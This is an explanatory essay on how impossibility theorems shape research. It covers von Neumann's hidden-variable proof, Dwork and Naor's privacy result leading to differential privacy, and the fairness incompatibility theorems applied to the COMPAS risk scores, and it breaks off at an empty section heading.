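# How impossibility theorems have steered, and sometimes misled, research on fairness and AI alignment

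## What does an impossibility theorem rule out, and how can it steer research?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method has all of a stated set of properties under stated assumptions. In artificial intelligence, such proofs matter most in algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions, such as scores for bail or loans, treat groups of people justly, and in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Researchers in both areas cite theorems as reasons to give up one goal and take up another, and some now cite them as reasons to think that alignment cannot succeed at all. Whether a theorem supports such a conclusion depends on details that people usually leave out when they repeat the result.

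For example, Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on curved surfaces in the 1820s implies that no flat map of any region of a globe, however small, can show every distance at the same scale. The required properties are flatness and a constant scale, and the range of cases is every region of a sphere. Cartographers kept drawing maps, using some projections that preserve angles and others that preserve areas. On a street plan of a town, the distortion is too small to notice.

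Every impossibility theorem derives a contradiction from a list of premises. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as an argument that certain assumptions are jointly incompatible with a theory's predictions, so physicists must abandon at least one of them. The proof does not show which one. In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher of science Radin Dardashti builds a general account around this point, sorting a theorem's ingredients into a goal, some physical assumptions, the mathematical structure that represents them, the framework in which the proof runs, and sometimes background facts such as confirmed predictions. People tend to conclude that the goal is impossible because it is the only ingredient nobody has yet established. But the evidence for the other ingredients varies greatly, and the mathematical structure often has little support beyond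 convenience.

Dardashti's main case comes from particle physics. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with "internal" symmetries, such as the one that exchanges protons and neutrons. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two could be combined only without mixing, and most work on the question stopped. A few years later three groups found a way to mix them. None was trying to get around the theorem, and their original papers did not cite it. Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries with Lie algebras, the standard tool, without listing that choice among their conditions. The three groups arrived at supersymmetry by using a more general structure, which had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s.

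From this history, Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem is at first best read as a "go theorem", a list of premises that someone might try changing. Most of Dardashti's cases are theorems that physicists later got around, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The advice also plays down a benefit of no-go theorems, which is that they reduce the number of theories worth considering. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, says physicists both love and hate the theorems for this reason.

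### Kinds of theorem, and what to ask of them

The impossibility theorems cited about AI are of five main kinds. Some, including the fairness theorems and Arrow's theorem on voting rules, prove that no method can meet all of a set of criteria, though it can meet some of them. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Information limits show that the available data are insufficient for the task, however powerful the computer. Undecidability proofs show that no single program can correctly answer a certain yes-or-no question for every input; the best-known such question is whether a given program will ever stop running. Computational hardness results show that even if a program can find the answer, it would take impractically long on some inputs. Most hardness results depend on an unproved assumption, such as that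 some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly.

A theorem *binds* a practical case when the case meets all the theorem's assumptions and needs the property the theorem rules out. Four questions help to decide whether a theorem binds a case.

1. Does the practical case meet the assumptions? Unwritten assumptions count too. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, observes that machine learning researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but tend to leave assumptions about values implicit, for instance that everyone shares one idea of fairness.
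2. Does anyone need the property exactly, or will a *relaxation* do, meaning a weaker version such as near equality in place of exact equality?
3. Is the result about every case, the average or the worst? A *worst-case result* shows that some instance defeats every method, and leaves open how common such instances are.
4. Does the result rest on an unproved conjecture? If so it is a *conditional result*, and loses its support if the conjecture turns out to be false.

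How a theorem affected a field is a separate question from whether it applies to the field's problem, because researchers can respond well or badly in either case. A theorem steered research well if researchers dropped an unattainable goal for one that produced results. It misled them if they abandoned an attainable goal, or if they began studying the theorem's setting instead of their original problem. The philosopher Federico Laudisa has made a complaint similar to the last one about quantum physics. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) questions the whole pursuit of ever stricter negative results, which Laudisa thinks lets people postpone the harder job of saying what quantum theory is about.

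### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance, so that the probabilities reflect only our ignorance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that many took as proof that no hidden-variable theory could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, as *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) recounts.

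The argument depends on how averages add. In quantum mechanics, the average of the sum of two measurable quantities, R and S, over many particles prepared in the same way equals the average of R plus the average of S, even when R and S can't be measured together. Von Neumann assumed that averages also add this way in every collection of particles, including hypothetical ones in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a collection, every particle gives the same result for a given quantity, so the quantity's average is its value.

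This leads to a contradiction for a particle's spin. In suitable units, measuring spin along either of two perpendicular axes gives +1 or −1. The sum of the two quantities can also be measured, by turning the magnet to a third direction, and the result is always +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix all three values and the values must add, then two numbers that are each +1 or −1 have to sum to √2 or −√2. But they can only sum to 2, 0 or −2, so under that requirement there are no hidden variables.

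The physicist John Bell accepted the proof's arithmetic but rejected its demand that the value of a sum always equal the sum of the individual values. In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, Bell (1966) explained that measuring the sum takes a separate experiment, and there is no reason for its result to equal the sum of two results that nobody obtained. The values need to add up only on average, over all the settings that the hidden variables might have. Bell also built a small model that the proof does not rule out. In it, a single number, spread evenly between −½ and ½, combines with the particle's quantum state to fix the result of every spin measurement. Averaging over that number gives exactly the quantum predictions.

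The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann had published the same criticism in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with additivity, and that von Neumann had no grounds for extending it to collections picked out by some new feature. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, locate the mistake more precisely. Von Neumann assumed that quantities have averages, that the averages add, that each quantity corresponds to one mathematical operator, and that sums of quantities correspond to sums of operators. He saw that hidden variables would break at least one of these four assumptions, and he blamed the two about operators. Because those two are central to quantum mechanics, he concluded that the theory would have to be "objectively false" if hidden variables existed. He never considered giving up additivity only for the hypothetical collections, which would have left ordinary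 quantum mechanics intact.

David Bohm had published a counterexample in 1952, more than a decade before Bell wrote. Bohm's theory built on an idea that Louis de Broglie presented in 1927. In it, particles have definite positions and move deterministically, and the theory yields the usual predictions. According to *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022), nobody could explain how the proof and the counterexample could both be correct. Bohm tried to in a 1951 letter, quoted in *Historical Debates over the Physical Reality of the Wave Function* (2026), by arguing that his theory escaped the proof because it had hidden variables in the measuring apparatus as well as in the particle. Bell thought this explanation was unclear or wrong, because if additivity is granted, hidden variables don't help, wherever they are located.

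Historians and physicists disagree about how much damage the proof did. *Grete Hermann* (2008) gives the standard account, in which physicists ignored Hermann for nearly thirty years and kept citing von Neumann. In 1963 Josef Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron still called the proof an "early and rather decisive answer". If that account is right, the theorem misled physicists into giving up on something that Bohm then showed was possible.

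In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), the historian and philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks argues instead that von Neumann *defined* the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together as whatever quantity has the right average. Additivity is then true by definition, and the substantive premise is that physical quantities correspond to the operators of quantum theory. On this reading, von Neumann proved that a hidden-variable theory must break that correspondence, as Bohm's does. Von Neumann also wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. Leading physicists seem to have understood that the proof was limited in this way. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker conceded to Hermann in December 1933 that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic theory. When Bohm's theory appeared, Einstein, Pauli and Heisenberg criticised its odd account of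 measurement, in which a particle at rest in a box can show a non-zero momentum once someone opens the box and measures it.

Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's assumption about sums of operators already defines the sum, and that under this definition additivity is a real constraint and can fail. *Hidden Variables* (2024) has since defended von Neumann's analysis again.

The proof's effect on research depended less on what von Neumann meant than on how his readers understood it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Dieks mostly documents a few eminent people, some of whom had discussed the matter with Hermann directly. By contrast, de Broglie, who had proposed a hidden-variable theory, admitted in the 1950s that he had thought the theorem ruled out more than it did. But his theory had met objections at the conference where he presented it, five years before von Neumann's book, so the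 theorem cannot fully explain its neglect. The theorem probably misled some physicists and gave others a respectable argument for a view they already held.

Finding the gap also led Bell to a new theorem. Having understood how Bohm's theory had survived, he noticed that it was non-local, meaning that events in one place could instantly affect distant particles, and asked whether any hidden-variable theory could avoid this. He proved what physicists now call Bell's theorem, that no local hidden-variable theory can recover all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that results of this kind lose their force when the question is whether engineers can build a classical system that reproduces quantum statistics, rather than what nature is like.

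### Dwork and Naor's proof about private databases

Hospitals and statistical agencies want to publish figures about populations without exposing anyone. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that a useful database cannot in general meet this standard.

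Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but combined with the database it reveals her exact height.

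The general proof turns the parable into a recipe. Assume that the database's answers are hard to guess in advance, as they must be if publishing them is worth the trouble. Someone who knows the data can distil from those answers a string of nearly random bits, use the string as a key to encrypt a secret about one person, and give the encrypted secret to an adversary. Without the database the adversary holds noise. With it, the adversary learns the answers, rebuilds the key and reads the secret. Access raises the adversary's chance of success by at least

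1 − (γ + μ + δ + 2^−ℓ)

where ℓ is the length of the secret in bits, γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of that length, μ is the most that anyone could achieve from the published answers without outside help, and δ measures how far the key falls short of perfect randomness. When all four terms are small, the gap is close to 1. A second version of the proof covers databases that blur their answers with noise.

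The result assumes no conjecture about computational hardness, and the attack takes little computation once someone has found a secret to leak. It is a worst-case result in one respect, because it shows that a single adversary exists with well-chosen outside knowledge, whom Dwork and Naor call "arguably contrived". They conclude that the obstacle is "usefulness itself", but warn readers not to infer that research on limiting disclosure should stop. Cryptographers had reached a very similar goal for encrypted messages, under computational assumptions, but there the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the user of a public database may also be the adversary.

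Exact privacy in Dalenius's sense was therefore out of reach for any database worth having, and the remaining question was which weaker promise would still be worth making. The height example contains a clue: Gross loses her privacy even if her record is not in the database, so leaving it out would not have protected her. In 2006 Dwork and Frank McSherry replaced the absolute promise with a relative one, *differential privacy*. Let K be a randomised procedure for publishing results. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

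Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, one person's participation can make any output at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, including her record barely changes her chances of coverage. Her height may still be revealed, but not because she contributed her data. For a group of c people, the bound grows to e^(cε), which is about 2.7 for ten people at the same ε. The protection is designed to weaken for large groups because the database exists to publish facts about them.

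This theorem steered research well. By 2010 Dwork and Naor could cite a general technique for reaching any chosen ε, and further work on statistical tables, machine learning and the design of markets and auctions. The theorem deserves only part of the credit. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* presents the new definition as a response to the impossibility result but traces the techniques to earlier papers. Researchers were already learning how to add noise to answers, and the proof helped settle what privacy guarantee the noise should provide.

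## What do the fairness incompatibility theorems prove?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and some American courts consult the scores when deciding on bail or sentencing. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that accused the tool of bias against black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that its predictions were equally reliable for black and white defendants. Within months, several groups of researchers proved that both sides could be right about the numbers, and that hardly any tool could have met both sides' standards of fairness.

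ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
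| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, here a new arrest. The *false positive rate* is the share of people not arrested again whom the tool flagged as likely to reoffend, and the *false negative rate* is the share of people arrested again whom it did not flag. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who were arrested again.

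ProPublica based its charge on the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe cited the positive predictive values, which were similar for the two groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equality on this measure *predictive parity* and confirms that COMPAS had it, within statistical error, at ProPublica's cutoff and every higher one. The error rates were unequal at all of these cutoffs.

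A judge looking at a high score wants to know its predictive value, which is how often people with that score reoffend. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is the chance that such a person gets a high score anyway. ProPublica made this argument in its reply to the company, writing that things look very different "from the perspective of the defendants".

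According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in assembling ProPublica's data raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error also distorts the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica relied.

### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

Chouldechova's proof needs only a two-by-two table. For a group of N people with base rate p, the table counts members by what the tool predicted and what they did.

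| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | true negatives (TN) | false positives (FP) |
| Reoffended | false negatives (FN) | true positives (TP) |

Of the pN people who reoffend, the tool catches all but the share FNR, the false negative rate, so

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.

The positive predictive value, PPV, is TP/(TP + FP). Solving for the false positives gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

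The false positive rate, FPR, is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting the two lines above, N cancels and leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too.

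Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of reoffending of 50 and 30 per cent, and a tool has a PPV of 70 per cent and an FNR of 30 per cent in each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 150 out of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 30 per cent. In the second group, the tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 12.9 per cent.

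The imbalance can instead fall on the false negatives. With the PPV still at 70 per cent, the first group could also have a false positive rate of 12.9 per cent, but only if the tool missed 70 per cent of its reoffenders. The identity fixes how the two error rates relate within each group, but the designer can choose where the difference between the groups appears.

There are two exceptions, neither of which applies to any risk tool in use. If every flag is correct, the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates, even if the tool misses many reoffenders. If every flag is wrong, the PPV is zero and the formula no longer applies.

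The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the disparity in Broward County the base rates account for. If COMPAS's PPV and FNR had matched their overall values of 61 and 37 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. That is a gap of about 16 points, compared with the 21 points that ProPublica found.

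Such gaps matter when a high score brings a heavier penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people rated high risk a longer penalty than people rated low risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. In the example above, if a high-risk rating adds twelve months to a sentence, people in the first group who would not reoffend serve about two months more on average than such people in the second.

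### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem about scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no flags at a chosen cutoff. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores meant as probabilities. They call people who have the outcome the positive class and everyone else the negative class, and set three conditions.

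- *Calibration within groups*: among the people in each group who receive a score of z, a share z has the outcome.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

Their Theorem 1.1 states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. They assume that the scorer already knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded features, so better statistics cannot get around the theorem. To do that, the features would have to determine the outcome completely.

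The proof takes a few lines. Calibration implies that, among people with the same score, the scores add up to the number who have the outcome. Adding over all the scores, the average score in a group must equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score in the negative class and y the average in the positive class. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, so both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who has the outcome then scores 1, and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so the second adds no restriction. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help tell people apart. Only some populations with equal base rates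 also allow a more informative fair score.

Exact equality is a lot to ask of real data, so the theorem would matter little if it failed as soon as the conditions were loosened. Theorem 1.2 covers this case. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of the positive class is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The theorem as stated promises only that f shrinks to zero along with ε. The end of the proof gives the function:

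f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾).

For any ε below about 0.7 per cent, f is √ε, so reducing f tenfold takes a hundredfold reduction in ε. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, f is about 0.105. The base rates in Broward County differ by more than that, 12 points, so a score this close to fair would have to be nearly perfect. At 2 per cent, f is about 0.166, and the theorem no longer constrains scores for Broward County.

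That does not make a 2 per cent tolerance attainable there, because the bound is a loose one. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive an exact equation from the same averages. For groups a and b and a calibrated score,

p_b(y_a − y_b) + (1 − p_b)(x_a − x_b) = (p_a − p_b) × [1 − (y_a − x_a)].

The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps that the balance conditions require to be zero. The right side is the difference in base rates, reduced according to how well the score separates the two classes in group a. With Broward County's base rates, the average gap can be held to two points only if people who reoffend score at least 83 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who do not. COMPAS separated them far less well than that. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risks correctly only about 64 per cent of the time. But an average gap of ten points requires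 a separation of only 17 points. How strictly the theorem limits a real tool therefore depends on how large a gap people will accept, and Smola and Smola stress that approximate fairness is achievable, unlike exact fairness.

### Other criteria that clash

Most of the statistical criteria that researchers have proposed for comparing groups are versions of three requirements.

- *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity or independence: the tool selects the same share of each group, or, for a score, gives both groups the same distribution of scores.
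- *Equalized odds*, also called separation or error rate balance: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in both groups.
- *Sufficiency*: people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups, whether or not the score is itself a probability.

Defenders of COMPAS used "calibration" to mean sufficiency, since a COMPAS score of 7 does not stand for a 70 per cent risk. Replacing each score with the observed frequency of reoffending turns a sufficient score into a calibrated one, so the theorem above also covers sufficient scores. Predictive parity differs slightly because it groups together everyone above a cutoff. If a larger share of one group's flagged members score 9 or 10, that group's flagged members will reoffend more often, even when each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

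When base rates differ, each pair of these requirements conflicts. Equalized odds and sufficiency are compatible only for a perfect predictor, as Kleinberg and colleagues had shown for calibrated scores. Demographic parity and sufficiency are incompatible even for a perfect predictor. The average calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, so identical score distributions would mean identical base rates.

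Demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only in a tool that predicts nothing. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof. Write TPR for the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. A tool selects a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of a group. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, the selected shares differ by

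(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the tool selects people who have the outcome at the same rate as people who do not.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with an invented bank that screens mortgage applications. Among the applicants, a third of experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of young workers do. If the bank approves 30 per cent of good and bad applicants alike in both groups, it meets both requirements, but its selection is no better than a lottery. If it approves 70 per cent of the good applicants and 30 per cent of the bad ones in each group, it approves 43 per cent of the experienced workers and 34 per cent of the young. It can still approve 70 per cent of the good applicants while approving 30 per cent of each group overall, but then it approves 10 per cent of the experienced workers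 who will not repay and 26 per cent of the young ones who will not.

Researchers knew about these conflicts before 2016. Smola and Smola note that researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

The theorem that gives *The Pokémon Theorem* its title instead concerns what a checklist of criteria can establish when a model passes every item on it. Each criterion requires some function of a person's data to have the same average in both groups. The function might be 1 if the model approves the person and 0 if not, for example. Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, chosen so that two groups share a vector only if their data have the same distribution. Let δ be the difference between the two vectors. Each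 criterion is also a vector, v, and the gap it measures is the dot product of v and δ, so a model passes when v is at right angles to δ. If the groups differ at all, δ is not zero. Passing any finite number of criteria means only that δ is at right angles to all of them, so a further criterion that points along δ would still show a gap.

For example, if everyone in one group is 40, and another group is half 20-year-olds and half 60-year-olds, the two groups have the same average age. But the average squared age is 1,600 in the first group and 2,000 in the second. Two other groups could match on both measures and still differ on a third.

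The result holds even when base rates are equal and no criteria conflict. Smola and Smola conclude that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair. The mathematics supports the narrower claim that no finite checklist can certify that two groups have identical data, at least when the data can take infinitely many values. The conclusion about fairness also requires assuming that any difference between the groups might be unfair, including differences that affect no decision. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a detected difference matters depends on the application. In their own experiments, the two most informative criteria accounted for about 90 per cent of the measured difference between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, although a set of Californian census data needed 30 criteria.

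### Arithmetic and judgements about fairness

The theorems show that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. After the proofs appeared, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". That claim goes further than the theorems, because a designer could equalize error rates instead, for example by using different cutoffs for different groups, though a high score would then mean different things for black and white defendants. Whether either disparity counts as bias is a moral question. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Corbett-Davies (2016) found "a subtle ethical question" at the heart of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

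The theorems also give no reason to prefer one criterion over another, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend any way of settling the conflict. Which criterion should take priority plausibly depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score means detention, a false positive harms the person detained, and unequal false positive rates distribute that harm unequally. But federal probation officers use a similar tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide who should get help in staying out of trouble. In that setting, people wrongly rated as low risk may have the most reason to complain.

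Giving up on algorithms would not remove the conflict either. Neither proof depends on how the scores or flags were produced, so both also apply to a judge who sorts defendants by intuition. As Mayson points out in the *Yale Law Journal*, judges, police and parole officers were making subjective assessments of dangerousness long before tools like COMPAS. If their assessments are imperfect and the base rates differ, they too must fail at least one of the criteria. However, judges seldom write down numerical scores, so it is harder to find out which criterion they fail.

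The theorems also take the recorded outcomes as given. COMPAS's critics and defenders both measured reoffending by new arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the people they arrest. If officers arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates of arrest will differ even if the base rates of crime do not. The theorems would still apply to predictions of arrest, but equal treatment with respect to actual crime might be possible. A tool calibrated to arrests would not provide that equal treatment, because it would overstate how often members of the more heavily policed group commit crimes.

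## Did the fairness theorems send research in the right direction?

The fairness theorems cleared up the dispute over COMPAS, and researchers who took them seriously did useful work. The theorems did more harm when shortened to the claim that fairness is impossible, which leaves out that the proofs concern particular statistics and exact equality. It is hard to say how much harm this did, because some of the habits that critics blame on the theorems predate them.

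### What researchers gained

Before 2016, people could reasonably hope for a standard set of tests that any fair tool would pass. Raghavan (2024), who co-authored one of the theorems, looks back on that hope in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* IBM, Microsoft and Google all offer toolkits for checking how algorithms treat different groups, and such checks might have provided a minimum standard for every algorithm. But when base rates differ, every realistic tool fails at least one of the simple tests, so a failed test does not by itself show that a tool is defective, and someone has to decide which failure matters in each case.

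One way to decide is to work out what is lost by imposing each criterion. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, did this for the detention of defendants before trial. They counted each violent crime prevented as a benefit of 1 and each detention as a loss of c, a number between 0 and 1. Detaining someone whose risk of violent crime is p then yields p − c on average. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is therefore to detain everyone whose risk exceeds c, whatever their race. They proved that if detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across races, the best rule still uses cutoffs, but generally a different one for each race.

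They then trained a risk model on data from 3,377 defendants in Broward County and compared rules that each detained 30 per cent of people. The table compares three fairness requirements with the single cutoff. "Low risk" detainees are those the single cutoff would have released.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
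| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cutoff has drawbacks too. Under it, 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants were detained. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32 per cent for black defendants and 14 per cent for white defendants.

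These estimates come from one county and use arrests as a proxy for crimes. The calculation also treats every detention as equally harmful, even that of a parent who is a child's only carer. Still, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turned a conflict between definitions into a trade-off between violent crime and needless detentions, which a legislature can debate. They also point out that separate cutoffs face a legal obstacle, because American courts apply their most demanding standard of review to racial classifications.

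Other researchers asked what someone must believe about the data for a fairness criterion to make sense. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as a college applicant's potential, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as school grades. One possible belief, "what you see is what you get", is that grades track potential closely for everyone, so a college should treat applicants with similar grades alike. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have the same potential, so a gap in grades comes from unequal schooling or biased measurement. Someone who believes this has a reason to admit equal shares of each group. Grades alone cannot show which belief is right, because nobody observes potential directly.

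Friedler and colleagues proved that without the first belief, nobody can guarantee similar decisions for people with similar potential. Their paper appeared in September 2016, so the theorems about COMPAS are very unlikely to have prompted it. It belongs to the same wave of negative results, and it stated an assumption that most proposals for fair algorithms had left implicit.

The theorems also led to new designs. Raghavan describes tools that pass some cases to a person. If the cases the tool keeps have the same base rate in both groups, the tool can meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions on those cases, although the theorem still applies to the tool and the person together. Other researchers showed that an official can apply a cutoff to a calibrated score and get decisions with equal error rates. The predictive values of those decisions still differ between groups, as Chouldechova's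 identity requires, but each score means the same thing for everyone.

### Near equality in place of exact equality

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the theorems misled people about what was achievable. They say researchers took exact equality as the goal, concluded that they had to choose one measure, and built audits and corrections around it. Practitioners, however, may be satisfied with a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 points.

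Bell and colleagues cite ten works as evidence that most methods enforce only one or two fairness measures. Four of those works appeared between 2009 and 2015, before the theorems, so the theorems may have given researchers a reason to keep doing what they already did.

The mathematical part of the argument is stronger. To see how much a tolerance helps, Bell and colleagues restricted each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) to whole percentages. They then used a program to list every combination of the six numbers that satisfies Chouldechova's identity in both groups and keeps the difference between the groups within the tolerance on all three measures. They repeated this for every pairing of 11 base rates between 1 and 99 per cent. The last column below leaves out the pairings with equal base rates.

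| Tolerance | All solutions | Solutions with unequal base rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,640 | 0 |
| 2 points | 9,964 | 844 |
| 5 points | 36,796 | 13,794 |
| 10 points | 199,314 | 136,896 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that fair models are "abundant rather than rare". The totals make the case look stronger than it is, because at 5 points nearly two thirds of the solutions have equal base rates, a case in which the theorems never ruled out fairness. The number of solutions also falls quickly as base rates move apart, from 1,116 for base rates of 50 and 40 per cent to 257 for 50 and 30 per cent.

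Not all of those 1,116 solutions are useful tools. At least 495 have predictive values below 50 per cent in both groups, which is worse than picking names at random in the group where half the people have the outcome. The counts also depend on the grid, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, so they are useful only for comparisons.

An example shows where the extra room comes from. Suppose that 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another reoffend, and that a tool has a PPV of 72.5 per cent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 30 per cent in both. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rates (FPR) are 26.6 and 17.7 per cent, a gap of about 9 points. Suppose instead that the PPV and FNR are both slightly higher than this in the first group and slightly lower in the second, so that each differs by 5 points between the groups. Both changes reduce the first group's FPR and increase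 the second's, so the gap shrinks to less than 2 points (first row below).

| Base rates | PPV | FNR | FPR | All gaps within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 75% and 70% | 32% and 27% | 22.7% and 20.9% | Yes |
| 50% and 30% | 75% and 70% | 32% and 27% | 22.7% and 13.4% | No |
| 50% and 30% | 75% and 70% | 65% and 60% | 11.7% and 7.3% | Yes |

With base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, the same predictive values and false negative rates produce a gap of more than 9 points between the false positive rates. The tool in the last row passes because it flags far fewer people, which keeps both false positive rates low and the gap between them small. But it misses most of the people who reoffend.

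COMPAS would have had to change in a similar way. Suppose its predictive values were 63 per cent for black defendants and 58 per cent for white defendants, close to the real ones. To bring all three gaps within 5 points, it would have had to miss at least about 51 per cent of black reoffenders and 46 per cent of white ones. It actually missed 37 per cent of all reoffenders.

None of this contradicts Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem, because Bell and colleagues studied tolerances too large for the theorem to be informative. At a relative error of 5 per cent, its bound allows base rates to differ by about 32 points, so it rules out no row of the table. The comparison is loose, because the theorem's error concerns average scores rather than error rates.

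They also give a formula for a neighbouring problem, in which equal accuracy replaces equal predictive value. If the base rates differ by d and the tolerance is γ, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the requirements is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

provided that γ is no more than half of d. With a tolerance of 5 points and a difference of 20, the share is 75 per cent. This is less of a rebuttal than it looks, because these three requirements can hold together exactly. If a tool's false positive and false negative rates are both 30 per cent in each group, it is right about 70 per cent of each group, whatever the base rates.

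### Fair selections and trained models

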